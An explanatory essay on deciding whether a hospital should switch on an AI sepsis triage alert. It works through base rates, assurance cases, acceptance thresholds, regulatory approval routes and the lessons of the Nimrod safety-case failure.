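A hospital that has audits, trials and service records still has to decide whether to switch a system on. Suppose it is considering an alert that flags emergency patients who may have a dangerous illness such as sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, 2% have the illness. The alert flags 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

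| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not ill | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the alerts are right, because there are 49 patients without the illness for every patient who has it. The share was similarly low, from 13% to 26%, in the four US health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model. Whether the alert is fit for its purpose depends on what staff can do with 1,140 alerts, what happens to the 40 patients it misses, and how well the hospital manages without it.

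### An assurance case for the alert

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when assessors began to require an explanation of how a system's design and checks together make it safe. Since the 1990s, engineers have usually set out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

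A useful case also records the doubts about the argument and the events that would reopen it. Pan and colleagues describe a "reliability case" with such triggers built in. The hospital's case might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the triage alert |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this department, at least 70% of patients with the illness get an alert and see a doctor within an hour |
| Argument | The alert flags 80% of ill patients, and doctors see 90% of flagged patients within the hour, so the total is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% |
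| Evidence | An audit of the diagnoses used as labels, a silent trial on 10,000 local patients, and a pilot that timed the doctors' responses |
| Doubts | The silent trial included only 200 ill patients; the pilot ran only in the daytime; doctors may already have suspected the illness in many flagged patients |
| Conditions that trigger review | A new version of the model or the record system; more than 30 alerts a day; fewer than 10% of alerts right; a death after a missed case |

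The first doubt is serious, because with 160 of 200 cases flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 74% to 85%. If the sensitivity were 74%, the total would be 67% and the claim would be false. The hospital would need about 1,250 ill patients, or more than 60,000 patients in all, to raise the lower end enough to support the claim. It could more easily support a claim of 65%, but it would then have to decide whether an alert that achieves only 65% is still worth having.

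The argument can also fail at the step that joins its parts. Multiplying 80% by 90% assumes that doctors see ill patients as promptly as the other patients the alert flags. It also assumes that nothing else can go wrong, such as an alert appearing on a screen that nobody watches at night. Bloomfield and Rushby want every such step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The hospital would therefore add a claim that its list of possible problems is complete, and find evidence for it. Early in a project, when there is no such evidence, they suggest leaving a placeholder marked as unsupported, so that nobody forgets the gap.

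The trigger based on the share of alerts that are correct is meant to detect a change in the patient population. If the illness became half as common, only about 7.5% of alerts would be correct, even if the alert's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### What can reverse the verdict

Suppose the department sees 200 patients a day, so the 10,000 patients arrive over 50 days. The alert then goes off about 23 times a day. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 5.7 hours a day. A department that can spare only three hours a day will check 12 alerts a day, or 600 of the 1,140 over the 50 days. If staff check them in no particular order, they will find about 84 of the 200 ill patients, or 42%, even though the alert flags 80% of them.

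Such a department would do better with a higher alert threshold. If this lowered the sensitivity to 65% but raised the specificity to 96%, the alert would flag 130 ill patients and 392 others. Staff would have time to check all 522 alerts, so they would find 130 ill patients instead of 84. A buyer who compared the two settings by sensitivity alone would choose the wrong one for this department.

The answer can also depend on how much harm a missed case does. With enough staff and no other screening, the hospital makes 1,140 checks to find 160 cases, or about seven checks per case. Seven checks take less than two hours of staff time, so the alert is worth using if finding a case early is worth more than that. It almost certainly is for an illness that can kill within a day, but it may not be for one that a patient could safely report the next morning, particularly if the checks delay other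 patients.

But most hospitals already have some way of finding these patients. Suppose nurses pick out 130 of the 200 ill patients without the alert, and 120 of those are among the 160 that the alert flags. The alert then finds only 40 more. Leaving out the 120 alerts for patients the nurses have already found, staff make 1,020 extra checks, or about 26 for each extra case. A hospital willing to make up to 15 checks for each extra early diagnosis should use the alert if it has no other screening, but not if its nurses already find this many patients. It should also consider other uses for the 255 hours of staff time that the extra checks take, such as a second nurse at the front desk on busy evenings.

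### Kinds of threshold

Evaluators need a rule for when a result is good enough, and the choice of rule can change whether a system passes. An absolute target sets a maximum rate of harm. A comparison requires the AI system to do at least as well as people or the system now in use. For some failures, evaluators allow no occurrences.

| Threshold | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute target | The alert misses no more than 50 ill patients in 10,000 | Pass, since it misses 40 |
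| Comparison | It misses no more than the scoring rule now in use, which misses 35 | Fail |
| Failure not tolerated | It never lowers the priority of a patient whom a nurse has marked as urgent | Fail if it happens once |

Absolute targets suit fields such as aviation, where the authorities have agreed on a number. They give designers a fixed goal, but they can be too strict to test. They also leave out how well the alternative performs. If the hospital had no scoring rule and its doctors missed 90 patients, rejecting an alert that missed 60 because the limit was 50 would leave 30 more ill patients undiagnosed.

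Where an absolute limit is hard to define, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same job or with similar systems. A comparison is easier to justify to the public, but the result depends on the baseline, so beating a poor scoring rule proves little. An overall comparison can also hide a shift in who is harmed. For example, an alert might reduce total missed cases from 60 to 40 while raising them from 2 to 8 among children.

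Singapore AISI advises evaluators to list the failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall. If one occurs in testing, developers must fix it and test again. Finding no such failure in testing doesn't show that it is impossible. Even if the alert never lowered an urgent patient's priority in 10,000 opportunities, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that it does so less than about 3 times in 10,000. It is safer to make the failure impossible by design, with a small program that lets the alert raise a patient's priority but never lower it. Testers can check that program far more thoroughly than they can check the model.

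Hospitals should choose the thresholds before they see the results, because a team that has just measured 67% will find it easy to believe that a threshold of 65% is high enough.

### Why the requirement rises with autonomy

The consequences of the alert's 40 misses depend on what it is used for. If it only adds a warning, nurses still assess everyone, and a missed patient gets the same care as before. If it sets the order of the queue, the 40 patients may wait longer than they do now. If it sends home every patient it doesn't flag, 40 ill people leave the hospital, or about 1 in 220 of those it discharges. To bring that down to 1 in 10,000, the alert would have to miss fewer than one of the 200 ill patients, a sensitivity above 99.5%.

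If a person checks a system's output, the system itself can make more errors and still be fit for its purpose. Suppose a hospital accepts one harmful error in 10,000 cases and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. The system can then make one harmful error in 2,000 cases, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 6,000 test cases without a harmful error. Without the reviewer, the system must meet the full target, which takes about 30,000. The reviewer's catch rate has to be measured, for example by planting errors in a test.

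Autonomy also adds to what evaluators must examine. Pan and colleagues extend the assessment beyond the model and its data to the system's permissions, stored information and actions. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account".

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that testing an AI component can ever justify the strongest claims. Engineers normally support such claims with a thorough understanding of the system's inner workings, which nobody has for large neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. In a system that discharges patients, a guard might block the discharge of anyone with an abnormal pulse or blood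 pressure. If 30 of the 40 missed patients had such signs, the guard would keep them in hospital, but the other 10 would still go home, so automatic discharge would remain unacceptable.

They acknowledge that guards are harder to build for some jobs. For example, a guard that stops a car from hitting another vehicle has to detect the vehicle, which usually requires AI as well. For such cases they propose layers of different guards, each simpler than the last, and they accept that the AI will still have to be trusted to some extent.

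### Who decides, and by what test

The legal and official routes to approval use different tests, and they give the decision to different people.

| Route | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft | Does the evidence meet the organisation's own objectives? | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Is the remaining risk acceptable for the intended purpose? | The provider, with an outside assessor for some systems |
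| Medical device law | Is the device safe and effective for its intended use? | The regulator in the US; for most higher-risk devices in the EU, an approved assessment body |
| British law on automated vehicles | Is the vehicle at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver? | The transport secretary |
| US defence acquisition | Is the system effective and suitable in realistic operations? | A senior acquisition official, after an independent test director reports |

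**NIST's framework.** NIST announced the TEVV-Athlon draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An evaluation under the draft consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, each related to something the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the triage alert, they might go as follows:

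1. Articulate and organise: the hospital states that it wants ill patients seen within an hour without longer waits for everyone else.
2. Define and construct: it chooses its measures and designs a silent trial and a pilot.
3. Apply and measure: it runs them.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results support and what remains uncertain.

Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests, because organisations often become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. Before relying on a supplier's results, he would ask what the evaluators did not test and whether the results apply to the buyer's own use. The drawback is that the same organisation sets the objectives and judges the results. A hospital eager to buy could set itself an easy objective, and a voluntary framework would not prevent this.

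In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must set measures and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test against them. But the article gives no figure for acceptable risk and no method for weighing risk against benefit, so it leaves much of that judgement to the provider. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a critique of an earlier draft, called the Commission's approach to acceptable risk unworkable and argued for tests of reasonableness, cost and benefit.

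The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

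One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that those standards cover. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. It is unlikely to help anyone decide how many missed cases are acceptable for a triage alert.

An outside body does not always check the provider's judgement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that putting high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require outside assessment. Manufacturers can still rely on official standards instead where the product's own safety law allows it. A triage alert could come under the Act both as emergency patient triage, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, and as a medical device. The provider would then follow the assessment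 procedure in device law.

The manufacturer of a medical device states what the device is for, and the assessor judges it against that statement. If the manufacturer says that an alert helps nurses assess adults, its approval does not cover use on children or automatic discharge. In the US, many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale for the same use, so the result depends partly on how good the older device was. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI devices in the EU will remain subject to both device law and the AI Act, although the Commission may remove duplicate requirements.

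A hospital still needs to decide whether an approved system is fit for its own use. A regulator may reasonably approve the alert for emergency departments in general, but a department with three spare hours a day should refuse it or choose the stricter setting.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. How much safer careful drivers are than that benchmark is unknown, but if they had half as many injury crashes per mile, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 64%, because its crash rate would be 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 36% of theirs.

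Regulators can instead define what a careful driver would do in a particular situation, as UN Regulation No. 157 does with its formula for cut-ins. This also reveals faults that a good average can hide. Careful drivers do not repeatedly enter lanes closed for construction, so a car that does falls short of the standard in that situation, even if it crashes less often overall.

Before full production of a major system, the US military judges whether it is operationally effective and operationally suitable. A system is effective if ordinary troops can accomplish their mission with it in realistic conditions. It is suitable if they can keep it in service, given its reliability, maintenance, training and supply needs. An AI agent that helps staff produce better plans might be effective but not suitable if it needs a software engineer at every headquarters. The Pentagon's director of operational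 testing reports the findings to the defence secretary and Congress, but a separate acquisition official decides on production. This separation makes a poor result harder to hide, though the official can still approve the system after weighing the findings against cost and urgency.

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the alert flags 90% of ill patients in laboratory tests, but in a pilot doctors see only half of the flagged patients within the hour. These results measure successive steps, so together they suggest that about 45% of ill patients would be flagged and see a doctor in time, far below the 70% in the claim. An evaluator who averaged a high mark for the laboratory test with a low mark for the pilot might wrongly pass the system.

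Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to weigh each result. Evidence counts in favour of a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. If $e$ is the evidence and $c$ the claim, one measure they describe is

$$\frac{P(e\mid c)-P(e\mid \text{not } c)}{P(e\mid c)+P(e\mid \text{not } c)}.$$

A value well above zero means that the evidence strongly supports the claim, a value near zero means that it barely supports or weakens the claim, and a negative value means that it counts against the claim. Good laboratory results are likely if the claim is true, say with a probability of 0.9. They are also fairly likely if it is false, say 0.6, because the alert can work well while doctors are too busy to respond. The measure is therefore only 0.2. Slow responses in the pilot would be unlikely if the claim were true (0.1) and much more likely if it were false (0.6), so the measure is −0.71.

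An evaluator who started with even odds would multiply them by 0.9/0.6 and then by 0.1/0.6 to get odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the claim is true. This assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as low, medium and high. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on their method, repeats their argument that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. The exercise is still useful because the evaluator has to ask how a bad system could have produced the same good result.

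Some evidence only seems relevant. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks whether a system's test results are correct, and that worked well on the system's previous version. If the requirements have since changed, its past success doesn't show whether it can check the changed parts correctly. They would give the evidence no weight unless someone could show that the changes don't matter.

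Evaluators should scrutinise an unfavourable trial as closely as a favourable one. The pilot may have used an older version of the alert, or taken place in a week when half the doctors were ill. It may also have been too small, like the Kenyan clinic trial, which neither established a benefit nor provided strong evidence against one. A pilot that timed the responses to 500 alerts and found half of them late is much harder to dismiss.

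Two studies sometimes seem to measure the same thing but disagree, as Epic's and Michigan's did on the first sepsis model. If the hospital can't find an explanation, such as a difference in labels, it should usually give more weight to the result from its own patients, staff and software version, provided that study was large enough. For example, a local study in which 8 of 10 cases got an alert is too imprecise to override a study elsewhere in which 700 of 1,000 did.

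Once evaluators know which link is weak, the hospital can try to repair it. It might assign a doctor to the alerts and repeat the pilot without repeating the laboratory tests. If the second pilot also fails, the hospital can narrow the claim, for example to day shifts, or reject the alert. Good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure that the hospital has decided not to tolerate.

### Whether assurance cases invite one-sided argument

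On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* of 2009 concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. A careful safety case would have prevented the loss, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

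*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the lawyer who led the review, describes how this happened. The Ministry of Defence paid the aircraft's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds for the safety case. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base took no part, and few of them knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire.

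Haddon-Cave's criticism also applies to safety cases other than the Nimrod's. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and the safety case becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Diagrams of the argument can make this worse, because they start with safety as the goal and their complexity can impress readers. Checking the paperwork doesn't solve the problem either. Haddon-Cave cites evidence from an earlier rail inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

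Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would examine dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, and written by the armed forces together with the people who use and maintain the equipment. At the hospital, the triage nurses would have a large part in writing the case for the alert, because they would probably know that nobody watches the alert screen during the night handover.

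Bloomfield and Rushby address the problem of one-sided argument by making the search for doubts part of the work. They call a reason to doubt the case a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because a pilot ran only in the daytime. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as records of flagged patients who waited three hours. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater, change the system, or explain why they accept the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a countercase, a full argument that the system does not meet its main claim.

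The countercase for the alert might be that most of the 160 patients it flags already look ill, so doctors would have examined them anyway, while the 980 false alarms delay care for everyone else and lead staff to stop responding after a month. If the hospital has no evidence against one of these claims, it can test that claim next.

Other researchers have tried to make the search for doubts more systematic. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the doubts that apply to published safety cases, although its usefulness to practitioners still needs testing. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage defeaters. Such lists can remind a team of doubts it would otherwise overlook, but a team under pressure to finish could treat them as a form to fill in, recording ten minor doubts and leaving out the one that would stop the release.

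Haddon-Cave wants less documentation, which is in some tension with Bloomfield and Rushby's call for more rigorous arguments and a record of every serious doubt. But Bloomfield and Rushby think greater rigour can shorten a case by removing evidence that authors include "just in case". A hospital can partly satisfy both by putting the claim, the main dangers and the unresolved doubts on the first two pages, followed by the detail.

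Recorded doubts are most useful when someone outside the project examines them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent external reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that they tend to be involved only occasionally and late, when changes are expensive. The hospital could bring reviewers in before the pilot, give them the raw results, and have them report directly to the executive who will approve or refuse the alert. It could also test the reviewers, as it tests the staff who check the alerts, by planting a flaw in a draft of the case, such as a result from an older version of the software, and seeing whether they find it.
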